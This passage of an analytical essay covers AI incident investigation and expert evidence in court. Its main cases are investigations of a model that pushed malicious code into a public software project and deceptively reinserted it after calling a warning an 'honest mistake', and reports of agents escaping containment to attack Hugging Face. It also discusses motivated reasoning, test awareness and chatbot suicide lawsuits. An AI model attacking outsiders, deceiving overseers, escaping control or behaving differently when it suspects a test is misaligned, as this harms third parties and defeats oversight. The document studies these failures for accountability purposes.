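**Who counts the answers.** Anthropic used AI graders to decide whether a passage called the internet real or whether a replay counted as an attack, and its staff could not check all of the grading. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a grader flags a fraction *s* of the passages that have some feature and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of those that don't. If the true rate is *p*, the grader will report

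*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

When the same grader scores two conditions with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the reported difference is

(*s* − *f*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)

With *s* at 90 percent and *f* at 10 percent, true rates of 50 and 10 percent are measured as 50 and 18 percent. The grader shrinks the difference from 40 points to 32, but it can't create a difference between equal rates.

This works only if the grader makes the same errors in both conditions. A transcript full of signs of the real internet might make the grader more likely to read an ambiguous sentence as an admission, and part of the difference would then come from the grader. The comparison between 79 and 1 percent isn't protected from grader error in this way, because it compares answers to a direct question with passing remarks.

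### Looking at the model's internal state

A model produces a large set of internal numbers, called *activations*, for each word it reads or writes. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary English. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a particular word.

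Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's paragraph indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no doubt that it was simulated. The template lens found signs of words like "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched sentences.

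If the tools were reliable, those figures would matter a great deal because they might reveal a doubt the model never wrote down. But the autoencoder can produce fluent descriptions of things that aren't there. To interpret the 19 percent, an investigator needs to know how often the autoencoder signals "real" when the model is in a properly isolated exercise. The 3.4-point difference on the template lens is small, and words like "perhaps" can express doubt about many things besides whether the internet is real.

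Anthropic also looked at 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4 percent), the autoencoder's output repeatedly described the model as rationalising, for instance as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's innocent explanation is that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the autoencoder may just have described the text.

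Anthropic calls the results inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive, which seems right. Researchers could test such tools on models trained to have a known reason for acting. Tools that used a model's internals did poorly in AuditBench, which is a good reason to run these tests.

The first method, reading the chain of thought, requires only an unredacted transcript. The second and third require a working copy of the model, and the fourth requires its weights. In the Hugging Face case, METR could use only the first method on the model that OpenAI had deactivated.

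None of the four examines training. Anthropic searched the training separately for a cause and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in some of the training runs it examined but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training was directly rewarding it. When Anthropic added more exercises designed to teach good conduct, biased reasoning fell on a separate test. This is evidence that training can reduce the problem, but it does not show what caused it.

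### Two teams examine the UK incident

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of what Mythos 5 did in AISI's July evaluation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, concentrate on the worst one, in which it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. Two teams rarely investigate the same AI incident in this depth.

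XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes that run. Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. When they failed, it looked for software that its target might be using and picked a project with no established connection to the exercise. When an outside developer warned that the submitted code was malicious, the model called this an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and then tried to put the malicious code back. It continued until it reached its text limit.

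AISI's own setup contributed, because some of the exercises prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attempted the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this fault. Anthropic later added a similar exercise, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release testing.

Järviniemi and colleagues used compaction in their experiments. They had the model summarise its work just before it submitted the malicious code, edited the summary, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment. They made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They also asked the model directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

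After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so its true rate of holding back is probably no higher than 11 percent. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 3 to 31 percent.

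This seems to conflict with the PyPI experiment, in which one clear statement stopped the upload completely, but the momentum effect may explain the difference. In the PyPI replays, the statement was in the last thing the model had read. AISI's corrections were inside a long summary, and the model then worked for many turns. The model was also further into its plan when AISI's replays began. Investigators could check this explanation by putting the same sentence in both places.

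### What counted as motivated reasoning

AISI's team also examined the arguments Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 that they considered clearly invalid. In 90 percent of its answers, the model pointed to a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. In 34 percent, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only route it had found must be the intended one, which assumes what it was trying to prove. In 12 percent, it cited the computer's clock, which correctly showed 2026.

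Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that this is probably a form of "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every one the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

The one-sidedness is the more persuasive point, but it needs checking. The investigators knew the maintainer was real, and people tend to judge an argument more harshly when they know its conclusion is false. A poor argument for the right answer may not have seemed clearly invalid to them. They could have asked outside readers who didn't know whether the maintainer was real to judge arguments from both sides.

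In the original run, the model's own summary called real people "personas" and parts of the real internet a "sim". AISI replaced these words with neutral ones before running any experiments. This was a fair way to test whether the model would attack without the misleading labels, and it did, but the experiments can't show how much the labels contributed in July.

Motivated reasoning also isn't confined to Mythos 5. Of seven models compared in these replays, six often attacked in circumstances where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear for just three models, all Anthropic's.

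### Why did newer models behave better?

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer Claude models attacked much less. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models detected that they were being tested.

AISI's best data on this come from 100 invented scenarios, each run several times. In each scenario, a model had already failed at a permitted task and could attack an outsider instead. When the model did not attack, the team recorded the main reason given in the model's chain of thought.

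| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
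| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected the attack to fail, and a more capable model with the same attitude might have carried out the attack. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mainly gave the right reason for stopping.

Järviniemi and colleagues hesitate to credit training for the newer Claude models' good behavior because those models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave badly when it doesn't suspect one.

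Mythos 5 attacked in 60 percent of runs, while Mythos 5.1 attacked once in 300. If 100 of those 300 runs contained no mention of a test, Mythos 5.1's attack rate among them was at most 1 percent. Suspicions that the model wrote down could therefore explain the whole improvement only if they appeared in almost every run.

It is harder to rule out that a model suspected a test without saying so in its chain of thought. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 percent of its answers mentioned an alignment test, though it had raised the idea in only 2 percent of runs while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the chain of thought isn't a complete record of what a model can work out.

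Anthropic has tried to use models' activations to measure suspicion of being tested that the models don't put in writing. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The share was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 for Mythos 5.1, 36 for Opus 5.5 and 43 for Mythos 5.2. The figures start after Mythos 5, so they can't show whether awareness rose sharply when behaviour improved. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction.

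A resampling experiment could address that question. Researchers could restart a newer model at the point where it first suspects a test, replace the suspicion with a neutral sentence, and count how often it attacks. As a control, they would need to replace some other sentence instead, since a neutral insertion seemed to affect the internal research model too. If attacks stayed rare, better training would be the more likely explanation, but if they rose towards Mythos 5's rate, AISI's worry would be justified. The model might suspect a test again a few turns later, so the researchers would have to keep checking.

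The attacks that did happen are also hard to interpret, because the models often said, correctly, that the situation wasn't real. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such attacks as important evidence of a fault anyway, because Mythos 5 also said its environment was simulated when it wasn't. That is a sensible warning, but the 30 percent figure still isn't an estimate of how often these models would attack real people.

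### Is this reproducibility?

By reproducibility, PCAST meant that different examiners reach the same result. The October reports come closer to this than anything else in AI incident investigation so far, but they fall short in several ways.

AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but its own technical report says the two teams worked closely together and shared and discussed their findings. Once they had done so, the second team to reach a conclusion was no longer working blind. It was in the same position as an FBI verifier who knew the first examiner's answer.

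They also shared some tools. AISI's simulated environment was its own version of Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5, which was also one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the results. If Claude models tend to grade one another's reasoning leniently, both teams' graders may have had the same bias.

Both teams had a stake in the findings. Anthropic had built the model. AISI had left the internet connection open and set some exercises that could not be solved within the rules, so it had a reason to focus on the model's character rather than its own test setup. AISI did publish those faults, and it has since stopped giving models internet access in tests of this kind.

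Anthropic studied the PyPI attack by altering individual results, and AISI studied the attack on the software project by altering summaries. Both found that evidence of real people changed what Mythos 5 said much more readily than what it did. This agreement across two incidents is the strongest support for the shared conclusion, because a quirk of one transcript or one editing technique is unlikely to explain both findings.

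The rates reproduce less well than the ranking. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time in Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI scenario, but tried to deliver malicious code in 1 percent or less of the runs in AISI's 100 scenarios. Even within AISI's work, Opus 5 often continued an unfinished attack that Mythos 5 had started, but almost never completed an attack of its own. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests differ in scenario, starting point and definition of harm. An expert who tells a court how often a model attacks must therefore also describe the test that produced the figure.

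Agreement between the two teams also can't show that either is right about the model's motives, because nobody knows the correct answer. Several examiners wrongly agreed that the Madrid fingerprint was Mayfield's. AISI has arranged for METR to review the transcripts as a third party. The review would be a better check if at least one of METR's investigators recorded an explanation before reading either October report, and if METR used another company's model for some of the grading.

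## Proving in court that a model caused an injury

A court can often decide an injury case without knowing why a model behaved as it did, but it has to decide whether that behavior caused the injury. Fire investigators face a similar task, because every fire happens only once and destroys much of the evidence of how it began. For decades they relied on supposed signs of arson that nobody had tested, and Texas executed a man in a case based largely on those signs.

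### Signs of arson that weren't

On 23 December 1991 a fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed the three young daughters of Cameron Todd Willingham, who escaped. Manuel Vasquez, a deputy state fire marshal, examined the house and concluded that someone had poured a flammable liquid through it. He told the jury that "the fire does not lie". According to David Grann's *Trial by Fire* (2009), he also testified that nearly all of the 1,200 or more fires he had investigated were arson, although he had no way of knowing how many of those findings were right. The jury convicted Willingham in 1992, and Texas executed him in February 2004.

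Vasquez had relied on signs that most investigators of the time accepted. Tests later discredited them.

| Sign in the Willingham house | What investigators inferred | What tests showed |
|---|---|---|
| Puddle-shaped marks on the floor | Liquid had pooled there | An ordinary room fire can leave the same marks |
| A web of fine cracks in window glass | The fire had heated up unusually fast | Water from a fire hose cracks hot glass this way |
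| Deep burning at floor level | Liquid had carried the fire down, since heat rises | A fire that fills the whole room burns the floor too |

One of the most important tests came from the prosecution of Gerald Lewis of Jacksonville, Florida, who was charged with murder over a 1990 house fire that killed six people. Lewis said the fire had started on a couch. Prosecutors hired two fire experts, John Lentini and John DeHaan, who set fire to a couch in a similar house nearby without adding any fuel. In less than five minutes the room reached *flashover*, when hot gases under the ceiling give off so much heat that everything in the room ignites almost at once. The fire left the same marks that investigators had blamed on poured petrol, and the prosecutors dropped the case.

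In 2005, instructors in Las Vegas let two furnished rooms burn for about two minutes past flashover, then asked 53 fire investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Three answered correctly for each room, when guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers. The investigators did worse than chance because they shared a false rule, that the deepest burning marks where a fire began. After flashover, a fire burns hardest where air gets in, so two investigators who followed the rule would have agreed on the wrong answer.

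Days before Willingham's execution, the chemist Gerald Hurst sent Texas officials a report rejecting the evidence of arson. In 2009 Craig Beyler, a fire scientist working for the state's forensic science commission, also found no scientific basis for the arson finding. Neither expert could show how the fire had started, so the right finding was "undetermined", which would have left the prosecution without proof of a crime.

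### Ruling things out is not enough

The National Fire Protection Association, a standards body, had published a better guide, NFPA 921, several months before Willingham's trial. It told investigators to form hypotheses from the evidence and test each one, but many resisted. In 1998 their professional association argued in a federal appeals court that fire investigation was not scientific enough for *Daubert* to apply. The court still upheld the exclusion of an investigator who had inferred arson mainly by ruling out accidents.

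The guide's 2011 edition explicitly rejected that kind of inference, known as *negative corpus*. An investigator may rule out causes, but may not treat ruling them out as proof of another cause that no evidence supports.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 fires in a town are arson and 60 are accidents, and that half of the accidental fires destroy all trace of their cause. If an investigator finds no sign of an accident, the fire is one of the 40 arsons or one of the 30 accidents that left no trace, so the probability of arson is only 57 percent. It would be even lower if the investigator had overlooked a possible kind of accident.

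An AI expert would make the same mistake by reporting, "We found no hidden instruction and no software fault, so the model must have decided to do it." An AI incident has more possible causes than a living room fire, and investigators have had much less time to learn what they are.

Doctors also work by elimination, and courts often accept their conclusions about what made a patient ill. But a careful doctor starts with a list of things already known to cause the illness, and elimination can then help choose among them.

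### Can it cause this harm, and did it?

Courts in drug and chemical cases ask two questions. *General causation* is whether this kind of exposure can cause this kind of harm. *Specific causation* is whether it did so in this person's case. If a chatbot were blamed for a suicide, for example, an expert would first have to show that a chatbot's replies can lead someone to suicide, and then that they did so in that case.

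Where good population data exist, experts can put a number on specific causation. The *relative risk*, RR, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people suffer the harm, and 30 in every 100,000 exposed people do. The relative risk is 3. About 10 of those 30 would have suffered the harm anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20, or 67 percent. In general, the *probability of causation* is

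(RR − 1)/RR

With a relative risk of 1.5, 5 of the 15 cases among the exposed are extra, or 33 percent. The probability passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes 2. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so some judges have treated 2 as a threshold. When *Daubert*, a case about birth defects and a morning sickness drug, went back to the appeals court in 1995, the judges required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk.

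The formula has serious weaknesses:

- **The relative risk may not be causal.** If lonely people use chatbots more, users will have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots have no effect.
- **It gives an average.** The people in the study may differ from the person in the case.
- **It can miss harm that came sooner.** If an exposure brings forward deaths that would have happened later in the study anyway, the total may not change.
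- **Benefits can hide harms.** Suppose 10 people in a group would have died without a chatbot. If it saves six of them and causes six other deaths, 10 people still die. The relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, but the chatbot caused 60 percent of the deaths that occurred.

The estimate is also uncertain. If a study estimates a relative risk of 3 but its data are compatible with anything from 0.9 to 10, the probability of causation could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent.

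### The suits over chatbot users' deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several others. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The case therefore set no precedent on what an expert must show to prove causation.

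Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". OpenAI answered that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

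A San Francisco court is now handling *Raine* as part of a group of cases. The group began with 12 suits in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), and had grown to 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself is going ahead after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

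According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in the San Francisco group say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Several also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The two sides disagree about whether product liability law covers chatbots, since courts have usually treated software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend mainly on causation.

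OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant but not decisive. California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, and there can be several such factors. The company would escape liability if the death would have happened anyway. A history of suicidal thoughts makes that more likely, but it may also make a person more vulnerable to a bad reply.

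Which effect matters more depends on how the two risks combine. Suppose a chatbot adds 20 deaths per 100,000 users, whatever their history. For someone whose earlier risk was 10 in 100,000, the probability of causation is 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. For someone whose earlier risk was 100 in 100,000, it is 20 out of 120, or 17 percent. But if the chatbot triples everyone's risk, the probability is 67 percent for both. An expert who tells a jury that earlier risk factors make the chatbot an unlikely cause is assuming that it adds roughly the same risk for everyone, and should have to produce evidence for that.

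The 100 referrals to help don't settle whether the chatbot caused the injury either, because a chatbot can give good advice a hundred times and then contribute to an injury with one reply. A long list of bad replies also doesn't show that any of them had an effect.

### What researchers know about chatbots and self-harm

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows how many people are at risk while they use ChatGPT, but not whether ChatGPT increased the risk. If its users had the same suicide rate as the world's population, about 9 in 100,000, some 70,000 of them would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT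 had no effect on anyone. The number of lawsuits, a few dozen, therefore can't establish general causation.

Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026). People who used AI every day had about 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms. The survey measured use and symptoms at the same time, so depression may have led people to use AI more. It also measured depression, not suicide. These are reasons not to rely on the 23 percent that a plaintiff's expert would get by putting 1.3 into the formula.

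In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. People who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this finding, like one from a survey, can't show that heavier use caused these outcomes. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one is worse than not using one.

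Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between the lower levels of risk. The study tested single questions, whereas the lawsuits concern conversations that went on for weeks or months. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This helps the plaintiffs show that the product had a defect, but not that the defect caused a death.

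None of this work compares suicide rates among similar people who did and did not use a chatbot. If the rate without chatbots is 10 in 100,000 a year, researchers making that comparison would need to follow about 780,000 users and as many non-users for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. To detect a relative risk of 3, they would need about 78,000 people in each group. OpenAI has enough users, and developers often release a new version to some users first. Comparing people who happened to get the new version early with people who got it later would remove much of the bias that arises if vulnerable people use chatbots more. Researchers would still need to link accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems.

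Plaintiffs may not need such a study. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with suicide when he hesitated. No expert had to estimate the relative risk of suicide from such messages. The court relied on what she said, when she said it, what he did next, and the common knowledge that people can talk each other into things. Chat logs could support a similar argument. It is uncertain whether jurors' experience of human pressure carries over to chatbots, but there is no obvious reason why a message would have no effect just because software wrote it.

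A claim can also depend on who introduced an idea in the chat log. Charbel Habib's 15-year-old son, Mathias, wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind" suffers in the presence of man. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", the Greek idea behind it, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That suggests a connection between the conversations and the boy's thinking, but an examiner should check who used the words first. The painting is good evidence that ChatGPT influenced Mathias if ChatGPT introduced them, and much weaker evidence if he brought them from a book. Even if ChatGPT introduced them, the painting is not good evidence that it caused his death.

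Other cases have a physical mechanism. In one, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can cause fatal seizures, so general causation should be easy to prove. The parents' experts would have to show that she followed the schedule, that a safe schedule would have been different, and that the difference caused the seizure that killed her.

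An AI investigator can help in these cases by rerunning the model many times on the same conversation. If the model gives a harmful reply in 30 of 100 runs, and an otherwise identical version with a stronger safeguard does so in 2, the weaker safeguard explains most of the harmful replies. The investigator can't rerun the person's reaction, however. How the reply affected the person is a question for a psychiatrist or psychologist, and an AI expert who answers it is testifying outside their field.

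### The rules a judge applies

A judge has to decide whether to admit an expert's testimony before a jury can hear it. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court excluded evidence from an early lie detector because its underlying principle had not gained "general acceptance" in the relevant field. This test is weak because people in a field may share a false belief, as fire investigators did when they generally accepted that cracked glass meant arson.

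*Daubert* replaced *Frye* in federal courts in 1993. Afroze's *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* notes that the Supreme Court suggested judges consider peer review and general acceptance as well as testing and error rates. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. Using the results of a depression survey in a formula about suicide would be a good example of such a gap.

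*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on experience or technical skill. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and the plaintiffs' expert looked for four signs that the driver had misused it. If he found fewer than two, he concluded that the tyre was defective. The Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony without rejecting inspection or ruling out other causes as methods. It found no sign that other experts in the industry used his particular test. An AI investigator who infers a model's intent from a personal checklist would be open to the same challenge.

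PCAST based its two kinds of validity on Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which now contains these requirements and another, that the expert's opinion rest on sufficient facts. Many judges had assumed that the jury should weigh these matters. In 2023 the rule's drafters therefore added that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the requirements are more likely than not met (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

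The San Francisco cases come under different rules. California still uses a version of *Frye* for new scientific techniques, and its judges must also exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A state court and the federal court hearing the murder-suicide case could therefore rule differently on the same expert theory about ChatGPT and suicide.

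Rule 702 also has a gap when no expert testifies. Suppose an analysis agent reads 100,000 messages and reports that a chatbot encouraged self-harm in 400 of them. The judge can examine how the agent produced that count if an expert relies on it, but Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply if a technician just prints out the result. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that the present rules already allow AI evidence without a human expert.

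The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters thought the rule was premature. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said prosecutors were already using AI output as evidence. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule yet. Under its revised draft, the party offering AI output would have to notify the other side in advance and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof of reliability.

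That exception could be useful if the other proof were a well-designed black-box study, because a judge would learn more from that than from an expert who describes the software but has never seen it tested. But the exception will not help anyone soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

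Neither rule would exclude the chat logs just because no expert testified about them. The log of ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine is a record of the event, and jurors can read it.

### How judges used these rules

The available evidence suggests that judges rarely excluded the forensic methods criticised in 2009 and 2016, though there is no complete count, partly because trial judges often rule without a written opinion. *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (2018), by Brandon Garrett and Chris Fabricant, examined 229 state criminal decisions that at least mentioned Rule 702's reliability requirement. Even in these cases, judges almost always admitted the evidence.

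Judges still relied chiefly on earlier decisions and the expert's qualifications to admit forensic evidence, or left the defence to question its reliability in cross-examination. The government also gave them little encouragement to change. In an article for the National Association of Attorneys General, Amie Ely advised prosecutors that the 2016 PCAST report did not bind any court, and noted that Attorney General Loretta Lynch had declined to adopt its recommendations.

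Judges have since become somewhat stricter with firearms examiners. *Judging Firearms Evidence*, by Garrett, Nicholas Scurich and Eric Tucker, describes growing scepticism, though judges have more often limited examiners' testimony than excluded it. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled by 4 to 3 that an examiner should not have told a jury without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

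Courts have been more lenient with software. Afroze describes a 2021 case, *United States v. Gissantaner*, in which an appeals court reversed a trial judge's decision to exclude a DNA program's results and did not require separate error rates for different kinds of sample. In *United States v. Miller*, nobody had to show that the facial recognition software was accurate, because the court treated its match as only a lead that a detective had then "confirmed". The detective already knew about the match, just as the second examiner in the Mayfield case already knew the first examiner's conclusion.

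The National Academy of Sciences committee cited research from 2000 by Michael Risinger showing that companies usually won when they challenged plaintiffs' experts in civil suits, while criminal defendants almost always lost when they challenged prosecutors' experts. If that pattern still holds, experts for plaintiffs in the chatbot cases, such as the Raines, may face closer scrutiny than the hair examiners did.

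### What California would have to prove

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state alleges unfair business practices and a *public nuisance*, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

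The state has an easier case on causation than the families do, because the transcripts record the attack step by step. Experts would mainly have to show the following:

| Allegation | What experts would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public | Its safeguards fell short of its public descriptions of them | Getting complete internal records |
| The attack was foreseeable | Earlier warning signs pointed to this kind of attack | Hindsight |
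| Poor safeguards caused the attack | Better isolation or monitoring would probably have prevented it | Rebuilding the test as it was in July |
| The danger continues | OpenAI's present testing still puts the public at risk | The company has changed its systems |

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Almost any warning looks obvious to someone who knows what happened next. To guard against this, an expert could give other security specialists the records from before the attack, mixed with similar records from tests that ended harmlessly, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If most of the specialists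 would have stopped OpenAI's test but few of the harmless ones, the state would have strong evidence for its claim. The risk need not have been high, since even a 2 percent chance that the agents would break into another company may justify precautions.

To show that poor safeguards caused the attack, experts could rebuild the July test and run it many times with and without proper isolation. They would have to use imitation companies. OpenAI has also deactivated the research model that ran most of the agents, and a newer model might behave differently. Engineers may be able to show from the network design that a safeguard blocking the route the agents took would have made the attack fail, but they would still have to consider whether the agents would have found another way out.

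The number of incidents is also in dispute. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap may reflect concealment or different definitions of "loss of control". An expert should write down one definition and have two people apply it separately to every case. That requires the full list, which the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

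The law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to consumers instead. The state also wants orders that would force OpenAI to change how it tests models, and these probably matter more than the penalties.

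Those orders depend on evidence about the present. OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, so proof that they were inadequate then would not show that the danger continues. The state's experts would need to audit the current systems, and OpenAI's experts would need to do more than report that they had looked and found nothing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to ChatGPT users, and that Iowa included a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. Courts in different states may therefore have to judge the same evidence about OpenAI's agents under different rules for experts.

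## Wording a conclusion the evidence can bear

Even when a judge rightly admits a method, the expert can claim more than the method supports, as FBI hair examiners did in most of the trials the Bureau reviewed. Jurors seldom see the underlying data, so they depend heavily on the expert's wording.

### Claims of certainty

Cole (2005) recounts in *More than Zero* what the court heard about Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. The government stated in an affidavit that the FBI's examiner considered it a "100% identification". Kenneth Moses, the independent expert, called the comparison "quite difficult" but still testified, without expressing any doubt, that the print "is the left index finger of Mr. Mayfield".

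Fingerprint examiners used to claim a "zero error rate". They argued that the method was perfect and that errors came only from people misapplying it. But every fingerprint conclusion a court receives comes from an examiner, so an error rate that leaves out examiners' mistakes is of no use to the court.

An examiner who declares a match "to the exclusion of all others" claims even more, since no examiner has compared the print with everyone else's. Banning the phrase doesn't remove the idea, because many people take milder words to mean the same thing. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (Aggadi, Zeller and Busey, 2024) cites research in which 71 percent of laypeople took a fingerprint "identification" to exclude every other person.

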